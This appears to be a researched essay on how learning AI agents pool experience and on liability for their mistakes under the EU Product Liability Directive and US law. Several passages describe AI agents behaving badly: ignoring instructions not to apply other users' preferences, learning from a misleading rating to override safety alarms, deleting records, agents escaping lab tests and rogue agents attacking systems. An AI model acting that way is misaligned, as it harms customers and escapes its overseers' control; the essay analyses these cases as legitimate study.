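When a supplier gives each shop a separate agent, each agent learns the same lessons by making mistakes with that shop's early customers. By the Lai–Robbins bound, a shop handling a thousand claims would lose roughly 6.7 satisfied customers while its agent found the better of two refund procedures, so a hundred separate shops would lose about 670. If the shops pooled their results and the same procedure were best everywhere, the bound for all 100,000 claims would be about 11 customers.

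Sharing also worked better in tests with language model agents. In *Who Remembers What?* (Wang, Unal and colleagues, 2026), five simulated users worked with seven agents on coding, spreadsheet and similar tasks. Compared with no memory, a private memory for each pair of user and agent raised the success rate by 4.3 percentage points, and one memory shared by everybody raised it by 11.5 points. On tasks that only other users with other agents had tried before, the gains were 1.6 points with private memory and 8.9 points with shared memory.

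The fully shared memory kept only 11% of users' preferences for how their documents should be written, no more than an agent without memory, while private memory kept 80%. Wang and colleagues therefore built a system that sorts each lesson by who may read it: one user with one agent, one user with any agent, any user of one agent, or everyone. The system gained 13 to 16 points and kept 80% to 90% of preferences.

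Wang and colleagues also planted made-up private facts in the agents' working files, such as a half-completed loan application. Agents opened a planted file in 11% to 26% of attempts, but at most 0.02% of checks found one of the facts in memory that other users could read. This is partly because the software that writes shared lessons never receives the material marked as private. Users' document preferences reached other users' memory more often, in 0.9% to 4.8% of checks. Wang and colleagues say that a real service would also need users' consent, a way for users to inspect and delete what agents have learned from them, and defences against people who deliberately contribute misleading lessons.

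Users whose agents make the early mistakes may gain little from sharing the lessons. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested shared memory on web tasks. It raised the success rate by 4.10 points for users with no experience of their own with the website, and by 1.30 points for users with experience of about half of the sites. For users with experience of nearly all of them, it lowered the rate by 0.13 points.

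Shared memory spreads errors as well. When Hu and colleagues replaced expert demonstrations with the agents' own less reliable attempts, success fell by 5.90 points with shared memory and 1.53 with local memory. The comparison isn't quite fair because the local memories held experience only from other websites, so they mattered less to begin with. In another test, some agents applied other users' preferences even though these were labeled by user and the agents had been told not to apply them.

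Cursor trains Composer's shared weights on live use, which pools experience even more completely. Pooling can spare many people from each running into the same mistake, but it also lets a few people's mistakes affect everyone. It is usually better for mistakes that somebody would soon notice and correct.

### Why users won't solve this by themselves

Exploration tends to fail when a company leaves it to users who choose for themselves how to use an AI system and share their results. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) show why in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*. In their model, users arrive one after another, and each sees all earlier results, makes a few decisions and cares only about their own outcomes.

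Suppose everybody knows that one way of prompting a coding agent works 70% of the time. Nobody has tried a second way, which is equally likely to have any success rate from 0 to 100%. A user with two tasks expects the second way to work half the time. Even if it works on the first task, the user's estimate of its success rate should rise only to two thirds, which is still below 70%. The user therefore has no reason to try it, and neither does the next user, who has the same information. Yet the second way has a 30% chance of being better. If users learned its success rate and then chose the better way, they would average 45 more successes per thousand later tasks, not counting any successes lost while testing it.

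Banihashem and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of decisions per user, there is always some chance that users permanently abandon the better option. Average regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of users. The result holds whether users care about all their results, only the best or only the worst. The simplified model has two options, perfectly rational users and a small penalty for each try. Real users may experiment out of curiosity, but relying on that is risky. For later users to benefit, somebody has to organise the exploration and decide who does it.

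### Losses that fall on somebody else

The organiser is usually a company, and it may not bear the losses either. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that can lose no more than their current budget. In its example, an AI assistant has one answer left and a budget of 10 points of user satisfaction. A satisfied user adds 10 points, a neutral one adds 1, a dissatisfied one subtracts 20, and a very dissatisfied one subtracts 100. If the budget runs out, the user leaves and the assistant loses nothing more.

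| Answer | Possible results | True average value | Value to the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for more detail | always neutral | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | 90% satisfied, 10% dissatisfied | 7 | 8 |
| Extremely detailed | 95% satisfied, 5% very dissatisfied | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best for the user. But the assistant counts each bad result as a loss of 10, so it prefers the extreme answer, which goes badly less often but causes far more damage when it does. A heavier penalty doesn't help: if the worst result took away 1,000 points, the extreme answer's true value would fall to −40.5, but the assistant would still calculate it as 9. The designer can instead reward a safe alternative, for example by giving more than 9 points for asking for detail. This works only if the agent has some action that can't lead to the bad result.

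With one answer left, the assistant prefers the moderate answer when its budget exceeds 50. If it has little budget and many answers left to give, it may instead become too cautious, because losing the user would also mean losing all future rewards.

The same calculation applies to a small company. If it earns a fee for each claim its agent settles but can't cover a large loss, it has a reason to release a version that usually does well but occasionally ruins a customer. Legal liability can change this only if the company has enough money or insurance to pay.

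### What clinical trials can teach

Medical researchers have long had to justify giving some people a treatment that may turn out to be worse. Chien, Deliu and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials*, cite seven widely used requirements: value for society, scientific validity, fair selection of participants, a favourable balance of risk and benefit, independent review, informed consent, and respect for those who enrol. Researchers must also be genuinely uncertain which treatment is better, a condition called equipoise.

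An agent's first trials of a new refund procedure could meet this condition. The occasional later retries that keep regret low are harder to defend, because the evidence already suggests the procedure is worse and the customer who gets it has no prospect of benefiting.

Even a trial that meets the usual standards can have serious consequences for its participants. In one study of whether AZT prevents mothers from passing HIV to their babies, 239 women received the drug and 238 a placebo. Sixteen newborns in the first group and 52 in the second had a positive HIV culture. Later researchers found that an adaptive design, which shifts patients towards the better treatment as results come in, could have saved 11 newborns without much loss of efficiency. But Chien and colleagues point out that such designs treat people differently depending on when they join, because later patients are more likely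 to get the better treatment. Similarly, the people a learning agent serves early on are more likely to be affected by its mistakes than those it serves later.

**Consent.** A shop could tell customers that its agent is still learning and offer a human instead, but customers have a real choice only if the human isn't much slower. Chien and colleagues note that adaptive trials are hard to explain, and that participants often believe a trial's main purpose is to help them. People's attitudes to risk also vary widely, so knowing the average attitude doesn't replace asking each person. In one survey, older Americans were willing to accept a risk of over 30% of death or severe disability within a year for a drug that would stop Alzheimer's disease at a mild stage. Asking users for consent also doesn't protect people who never use the system. Overdorf and colleagues mention residents of steep or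 narrow streets through which the navigation app Waze has sent heavy traffic.

**Compensation.** In a trial of the COVID-19 drug remdesivir, an interim analysis found that treated patients recovered 31% faster, and the sponsor then offered the drug to patients on the placebo. A shop can often go further. Once its agent has learned the December rule, the shop can search its records for returns the agent wrongly refused and refund those customers, including the ones who gave up without complaining. This costs little more than the shop already owed.

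Paying people for taking part in trials can also be cheap. In the example with a hundred shops, the bound implies about 37 uses of the worse procedure. Paying $20 for each would cost $740, or less than one cent per claim. The shops would need to know which choices were trials, which is easy if a bandit algorithm makes the choices but difficult if a language model does. Paying every customer the agent has harmed, whatever the reason for the mistake, would be simpler. It would also give the supplier a stake in the losses, if the supplier pays.

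A shop could limit the harm from its agent's early mistakes by letting it learn on $20 orders before it handles $2,000 ones, much as drug trials check safety in a few people before they expand. But the agent may then never learn about the customers it was kept away from. Medical trials have had a similar problem. Vaccine trials have historically excluded pregnant women to protect them, which often left them and their infants without protection against serious infections. In the cardiovascular trials that inform coverage decisions by Medicare, the US insurance programme for the elderly, participants were 60 years old on average and 75% were men, whereas the average Medicare patient was 75 and fewer than half were men. A shop that starts its agent on small, routine orders therefore needs to introduce large orders and unusual requests later, under supervision, instead of assuming that what the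 agent learned will carry over.

Mistakes on small orders can still be serious for the customer, because someone who spends $20 may need the refund more than someone who spends $2,000. Starting with small orders could therefore put most of the burden of the agent's learning on poorer customers, much as the algorithm with the lowest total regret puts it on group A. The shop can at least afford to compensate them in full, because the sums are small.

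## Who is liable when a learning agent causes harm

A shop can afford to repay small losses voluntarily, but the law sometimes requires it or its supplier to pay. Nobody can sue the agent, because it isn't a legal person.

The simplest claim is against the shop. A customer who is refused a return that the shop's terms allow can still demand the money, whether a person, a fixed program or a learning agent made the decision. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument, which was in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate.

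Someone who has no contract with the supplier usually needs to show either that the product was defective or that the supplier was careless. In the EU, the rules on defective products change on 9 December 2026.

### What the new EU rules cover

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were careful. It replaces a directive from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Software counts as a product, including software that runs in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A company that sells another company's agent under its own name also counts as a manufacturer. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software unless someone develops or supplies it commercially.

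Only people, not companies, can claim under the Directive, and only for certain kinds of damage. Article 6 covers death and injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used only for work, and loss of data that isn't used for work. Someone who suffers one of these can also recover the financial losses that follow, such as lost income. Financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy is not enough by itself. So when the refund agent pays someone else with the customer's name or refuses a valid December return, the customer has no claim under the Directive, even if the agent is defective.

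A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Article 7 lists circumstances that courts must consider, including two that matter especially for learning agents. Courts must consider how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product (Article 7(2)(c)). If the manufacturer kept control of the product after release, they must also consider the product as it was when that control ended (Article 7(2)(e)).

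The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) goes further in its recitals, which explain the articles and help courts interpret them. Under recital 32 of the adopted text, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. A warning that the agent is still learning would not make an unsafe agent safe in law, because manufacturers can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. However, an agent is not defective merely because a later version is better, so improvement with experience alone doesn't prove that it was defective at the start.

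### Defects that appear after release

Under Article 11(1)(c), a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms* (Narayanan and Potkewitz, 2024) calls this the later-defect defence. The defence makes sense for a kettle that its buyer damaged, but for a learning agent it could defeat most claims over harm from false lessons, because the agent had not yet learned them when it was released.

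Article 11(2) removes the defence when the defect is due to software, a software update, a missing safety update, a connected digital service or a substantial modification, provided the cause is within the manufacturer's control. Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control if it makes or authorises the change, or if it can supply updates. A supplier that runs an agent in the cloud therefore keeps control for as long as it runs the service.

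The adopted text makes it hard to argue that a chatbot's unpredictable reasoning is beyond its manufacturer's control. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests this as one possible reading, but it discusses the earlier proposal. The adopted text's definition of control does not depend on whether the manufacturer can predict the product's behaviour, and recital 50 mentions machine-learning algorithms as a source of later defects for which manufacturers remain liable.

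The definition gives suppliers an incentive to give up the ability to update their agents. A supplier that delivers an agent as a file and keeps no way to update it may regain the later-defect defence, but it can no longer fix a dangerous fault.

A manufacturer has another defence if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, either at release or while the product was under its control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company itself knew. Bakman and colleagues' proof that black-box tests can't certify a future update probably wouldn't help suppliers much, because they can test the model again after the update, while they still control it. A fault too rare for any affordable test to find is a harder case, and courts have yet to decide how the defence applies to it.

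Learning can also change which law applies. Under recital 40, if continuous learning substantially modifies an AI system, the modified system counts as released at the moment of the change. An agent from 2025 could then come under the new rules, and the ten-year limit on claims would start again. But *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that European product safety law assumes distinct releases, and that it is unclear whether a company has supplied a product "again" when the same copy merely behaves differently. The recital settles this for liability, though a court would still have to decide which of an agent's many small changes made the modification substantial.

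### Proving the defect

The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. For a learning agent, that usually means rerunning the case, which requires access to the agent's memory and weights. Under Article 9, once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it has, and to compile it into new documents if necessary. The text mentions compiling and classifying existing evidence, so it probably doesn't oblige a supplier to rerun the case.

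Article 10 also tells courts to presume some facts unless the company disproves them:

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence | the defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | the defect |
| The product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use | the defect |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | the causal link |
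| Proof is excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | the defect, the causal link or both |

The last row matters most for learning agents. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and claimants don't have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes proof difficult.

A supplier could try to rebut a presumption by rerunning the case without the suspect lesson. But if the agent still does the same thing, the rerun may have revealed another defect.

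When an agent overwrites its notes, the company can no longer disclose the old ones. If the law requires a product to keep logs, missing logs support a presumption that the product is defective. The AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, which normally don't include refund agents. A supplier that keeps no old notes might therefore have less to disclose than a more careful competitor, although a court might then more readily accept that the claimant's case is excessively difficult to prove.

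### A dangerous rule from one customer

Suppose the shop also sells internet-connected heaters, and a European supplier runs the shop's agent in the cloud. One customer's heater shuts down with an overheating alarm. The agent restarts it remotely, the alarm turns out to be false, and the customer gives a high rating. The agent then stores a rule to restart heaters after overheating alarms. A week later, it restarts a heater in another home, where the alarm is real, and a fire destroys the furniture.

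The furniture is private property, so Article 6 covers it. A court would probably also find a defect, since people can expect an agent not to override safety alarms just because of one good rating.

The supplier would argue that the defect arose after release, because the rule did not exist then. Article 11(2) should remove this defence, since the supplier runs the agent and can update it. The Directive doesn't define software, so the supplier might reply that a stored note is data instead. The claimant can avoid this argument by saying that the defect is in the software that allowed one rating to create such a rule. That flaw was present at release, so the later-defect defence wouldn't apply anyway.

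The misleading rating doesn't help the supplier either. Under Article 13, a third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, even if the third party misled the agent deliberately. The court could reduce the compensation if the furniture's owner was also at fault, for example by ignoring an instruction to unplug the heater.

The heater's manufacturer may also be liable if it agreed to let the agent connect to its heaters. Merely making the connection technically possible does not count as agreement. If both companies are liable, the customer can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can seek a contribution from the other under national law.

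### A shop that fine-tunes its own agent

Suppose the shop fine-tunes the agent on a month of exchange requests, and the agent stops checking alarm codes before it restarts heaters. Article 8(2) makes the shop liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplied it or put it into service.

Product safety rules may define what counts as a substantial change. If they don't, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk.

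The likely results are as follows:

| How the shop fine-tunes the agent | Supplier | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| With the supplier's own fine-tuning service | liable, because it carries out or authorises the change | liable only if it presents the agent as its own product |
| On downloaded weights, with a substantial change | liable for defects present at release | liable as a manufacturer |
| On downloaded weights, with a change that is not substantial | liable for defects present at release | not liable under the Directive |

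The table assumes that the supplier can't update the downloaded agent. In the bottom row, a victim may have no claim under the Directive. If fine-tuning introduced the defect, the supplier can use the later-defect defence, and the shop is not a manufacturer. The victim would then have to show that the shop was careless.

It is also unclear whether a shop that keeps the modified agent for its own use has "put it into service". Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, an Austrian guide for small businesses, argues that a tax adviser who uses ChatGPT to draft letters does not become a manufacturer. That seems right for an unmodified tool, but the Directive's definition of a manufacturer includes someone who develops a product for their own use. A shop that retrains an agent and lets it deal with customers therefore has less reason to assume it won't be treated as a manufacturer.

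A business that modifies a product can avoid liability by proving that the defect concerns a part it did not affect. This is easy to prove for a bicycle with new brakes and a faulty frame, but a model has no separate part that handles alarm codes. The shop's best evidence would come from running the original weights on the same case. If the original agent also restarts the heater, fine-tuning probably didn't cause the defect. If the original agent doesn't, the supplier has good evidence for its own defence.

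The claimant could still argue that the original agent was defective because its supplier should have expected ordinary fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals in most of the models they tested, so a supplier that invites customers to fine-tune its agent would struggle to call such damage unforeseeable.

### An agent that deletes a firm's records

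If the agent deletes five years of the shop's accounts, the shop can't claim under the Directive because it is a company. A self-employed shopkeeper is a person but can't claim for the accounts either, because Article 6 doesn't cover data used for professional purposes. Recital 22 also excludes data used only partly for work.

The rule for physical property is more generous because it excludes only things used exclusively for work. If the heater fire destroys a laptop used for both work and family life, the owner can claim for the laptop but not for an address book of clients and friends stored on it. Family photographs on the laptop are covered, but there is no material loss if the owner can restore them from a backup for free.

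The Directive leaves a similar gap for purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that on 13 October 2026, JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any resulting losses. If the agent then pays the wrong person, the customer can't recover the money from the agent's manufacturer under the Directive.

These are the losses office agents are most likely to cause. The victim of the wiped database or the misdirected payment has to rely on a contract or on national rules about fault.

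### Where the new rules are in force

A directive tells EU countries what their national law must achieve, and they have until 9 December 2026 to write this one into that law. People generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company before their country has done so, although courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible.

According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished adopting the directive by late summer. Another twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five had made no known progress. Germany followed when its parliament passed the new law on 8 October and the official gazette published it on 27 October, as Januschewsky reports. Austria had consulted on a ministry draft but had no government bill before parliament by 4 December. So at least four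 countries have adopted the rules, and some others will almost certainly miss the deadline. Northern Ireland must also adopt them, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

The Directive mostly forbids countries from setting stricter or more lenient rules, but it allows some differences. Reed Smith notes that Finland will continue to deny manufacturers the state-of-knowledge defence, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering. Finland and Sweden also propose a test that is easier for claimants to meet than "excessive difficulties", and this may conflict with the Directive.

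### The learner driver's standard of care

A claim for negligence requires proof that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. A learning agent raises the question of whether courts should expect less of it while it learns. English and Australian courts have considered the same question for human learners.

In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), a learner driver panicked on a bend, mounted the pavement and hit a lamp post, breaking the kneecap of the friend who was teaching her. The English Court of Appeal held that she owed him the same care as a qualified driver. According to PolyU's *Nettleship v Weston 1971 (CA)*, the judge Lord Denning explained that civil law does not excuse a driver for being a learner. The friend received half of his damages, according to a later judgment, *Hinkson v Holder* (vLex).

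The learner also argued that her friend had accepted the risk. Denning replied that this defence requires the injured person to have agreed, expressly or by implication, to give up the right to sue. Knowing about the risk, or even being willing to take it, is not enough. A notice at the refund desk saying that the agent is still learning would fall well short of such an agreement.

*Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* applied the same idea to a hospital. A junior doctor treating a premature baby put a catheter into a vein instead of an artery, so the monitor gave misleading oxygen readings. In 1986, most of the Court of Appeal judges held that the standard of care depends on the post and its tasks, not on the experience of the person who fills it. They found that the junior doctor was not negligent, because he had asked a senior colleague to check his work, but that the colleague was negligent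 for missing the mistake. One judge disagreed about the standard and would have held the junior doctor only to that of someone with his experience, leaving the hospital to answer for putting him in that position. The House of Lords later ordered a new trial on what had caused the baby's blindness, but left the ruling on the standard of care in place.

In *Cook v Cook* (1986), the High Court of Australia held that a learner driver owed a supervising passenger only the care expected of an unqualified and inexperienced driver. The court abandoned that rule in a case where an unlicensed 16-year-old had crashed and left the passenger supervising him tetraplegic (summarised in the court's *Paul Anthony Imbree v Jessie McNeilly and Qantas Airways Limited*, 2008). *Imbree v. McNeilly* (2009), an article on the case, explains that Chief Justice Gleeson wanted an objective standard that did not vary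 with the driver's personal attributes.

The supervisor still bore part of the loss, because the High Court of Australia (2008) restored a 30% reduction in his damages for his own carelessness. That left him with over $6.6 million of the $9.5 million or more that the trial judge had assessed. An intermediate court would have cut the damages by two thirds. So people who supervise a learner can lose part of their compensation for supervising badly, but not because the learner was inexperienced.

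### Should learning agents get an allowance?

These cases don't apply directly to agents, because an agent has no legal duties to breach. A court has to ask whether a company took reasonable care when it built, released or supervised the agent. Employers are usually liable for their employees' negligence at work, but *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that this rule fits autonomous agents badly. A company may lack the control that the rule requires over an agent's unforeseeable actions, so it could profit from the agent while avoiding liability for the harm.

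There is a strong case against letting a company defend itself by saying that its agent was new to the job. The customer suffers the same loss whether or not the agent is experienced, and usually can't tell which it is. The company decides when the agent is ready, and unlike a learner driver, the agent can practise thousands of times in a simulation first.

Excusing a beginner's mistakes would also weaken a company's incentive to have its agent practise. Suppose a period of supervised practice costs the company $3,000 and prevents 40 mistakes that would cost customers $100 each. The practice is worthwhile because it prevents $4,000 of losses. But if the law excuses those mistakes, the company can save $3,000 by skipping the practice and leave customers to bear the $4,000.

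Courts would also have difficulty deciding when the allowance for beginners ends. A driving test marks the end of a person's time as a learner, but an agent that never stops learning could count as a beginner indefinitely. Courts would also have to distinguish beginners' errors from ordinary mistakes and from errors caused by false lessons.

Negligence law doesn't make anyone pay for every mistake. If a company had to pay for all the mistakes its agent made while learning, it might stop the agent from exploring or never release it. Yet some things can be learned only on the job, and mistakes made while learning them can benefit many later customers. A competent new employee who had no way of finding out about the December rule would also refuse the return, so the agent's decision is not careless, though the shop may still owe the refund under its own terms. A small trial of a promising refund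 procedure can also be reasonable. But paying a customer without checking the account number is careless, however new the agent is.

Another objection is that an agent may be safer than people overall but make mistakes that no person would. Say human clerks carelessly pay the wrong customer ten times per thousand claims, and the agent does so four times. Even without an allowance, the shop pays for four mistakes with the agent and ten with the clerks, so it still has reason to choose the agent. The objection would be stronger if courts judged agents more harshly than clerks for the same mistake.

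On balance, outsiders should not receive less compensation because the agent that harmed them was still learning. But *Wilsher* suggests that recognising an unfamiliar case and asking a competent person can itself be reasonable care, so a company that builds its agent to do this should have a better defence than one that lets it guess.

Legal scholars have proposed standards that focus on design. *Operational Agency* (2026) would compare a company with a prudent expert AI developer, whose greater skill calls for greater care. It would treat safeguards and human oversight as evidence of that care. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard", under which an agent's interface and architecture must make it plan its actions with the user. A single request for permission during setup means little once an agent has been acting independently for months. However, a user who knowingly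 waives a specific safeguard might bear more of the loss.

### Fault claims in the EU

A victim of negligence in the EU has to rely on national law, without the presumptions in the new Product Liability Directive. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier. According to *Manipulation and the AI Act*, the proposal would have required courts to presume a causal link if the claimant showed that the defendant had broken a relevant legal duty, that the breach had probably influenced the AI's output, and that the output had caused the damage. This could have helped the shop with the deleted accounts, which can't use the product liability rules.

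The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the withdrawal was part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the EU more competitive. In a debate in October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. The AI Act allows for fines but doesn't give an injured person a general right to compensation.

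*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) notes that recent incidents have also raised the question of who is responsible for harm that agents cause during testing. Under the new product rules, a manufacturer has a defence if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. This defence could apply when an agent escapes from a laboratory test and damages someone's computer. The Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak wants a liability law that also covers development and testing.

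### The law in the United States

US product liability is mostly state law. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of that law, liability depends on whether a product was defective "at the time of sale or distribution", as *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) notes. A harmful rule that an agent learns a year later therefore doesn't by itself make the product defective. The claimant would have to argue that the design was already defective because it allowed the agent to learn such rules, or that the supplier gave inadequate warnings.

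A design claim commonly requires the claimant to show that the manufacturer could reasonably have used a safer alternative. One possible alternative from research on agents' memory is GRASP's regression test for new skills. A claimant could argue that a similar test would have caught the harmful rule, and the supplier could reply that such tests are expensive and miss some harmful changes. Even if a safer alternative existed, US courts generally don't award damages for purely financial losses in product liability cases, so business customers face much the same gap in protection as in Europe.

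Congress has considered going further. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the Senate in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties have more recently sought to make the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable, partly in response to cyberattacks by rogue agents. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. These proposals focus on severe harm, and one limited to cyberattacks would do little for a shop whose agent paid the wrong people.

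### Contracts

Under Article 15 of the Directive, a supplier can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person. But where the Directive doesn't apply, as with a firm's lost records, who pays often depends on the contract. Software suppliers commonly limit their liability to the previous year's fees and exclude lost data and profits altogether. Suppose the shop pays $500 a month for its agent, and restoring the deleted accounts costs $60,000. Even if the contract covers lost data, under a one-year limit the supplier would pay $6,000 and the shop would pay the remaining $54,000.

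A limit based on past fees is especially low for early mistakes. If the agent deletes the accounts after two months, the shop will have paid only $1,000, and some contracts would limit its claim to that amount. The shop could instead ask for a fixed minimum limit, or for a higher limit during the first months.

Reed Smith advises companies to settle in their contracts who is responsible for safety updates, who compensates whom, and who must provide the information needed to defend a claim. For a learning agent, that information should include old versions of its notes and weights, because without them neither side can show whose change caused the damage. The contract could also make the supplier pay for harm caused by lessons that spread through its shared memory or weights, and the shop pay for harm caused by rules its own staff taught the agent.

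Under Article 12, a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its own product can also agree in advance not to recover losses from that company. The injured person can still claim from either company, so the agreement only affects which of them finally bears the loss. It may help small developers stay in business, but it also weakens their incentive to prevent errors, unless the manufacturer checks their work.

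### Insurance

Insurance made the strict standard for learner drivers easier to accept. Mrs Weston's friend had checked that her policy covered passengers before he agreed to teach her. The Directive, however, doesn't require manufacturers to carry insurance, so a person with a valid claim may receive nothing from a small supplier that has gone bankrupt. Countries may set up compensation schemes for such cases but don't have to.

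*Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a press release for German insurance brokers, warns that the new law may leave businesses with gaps in their insurance cover. Reed Smith recommends checking product liability, cyber and professional policies for exclusions and for how they divide responsibility for losses such as deleted data or psychological injury. A shop should also ask whether its policy still covers the agent after the agent changes, because the insurer may have based the price on the version it was shown.

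Learning makes that price difficult to set. Records of past claims are less useful if the agent that caused them has since changed, and lessons shared between agents can cause many claims at once. Suppose 10,000 shops each have a 1% chance per year of losing $50,000 because of their agent. Expected losses total $5 million a year, and if the agents fail independently, actual losses will usually be close to that. If all the agents share weights and one bad update affects every shop, there may be no claims for decades and then $500 million in a single year. The average is the same in both cases, but the insurer needs far more capital in the second, so it would probably charge more or limit what it pays for losses from any one update.
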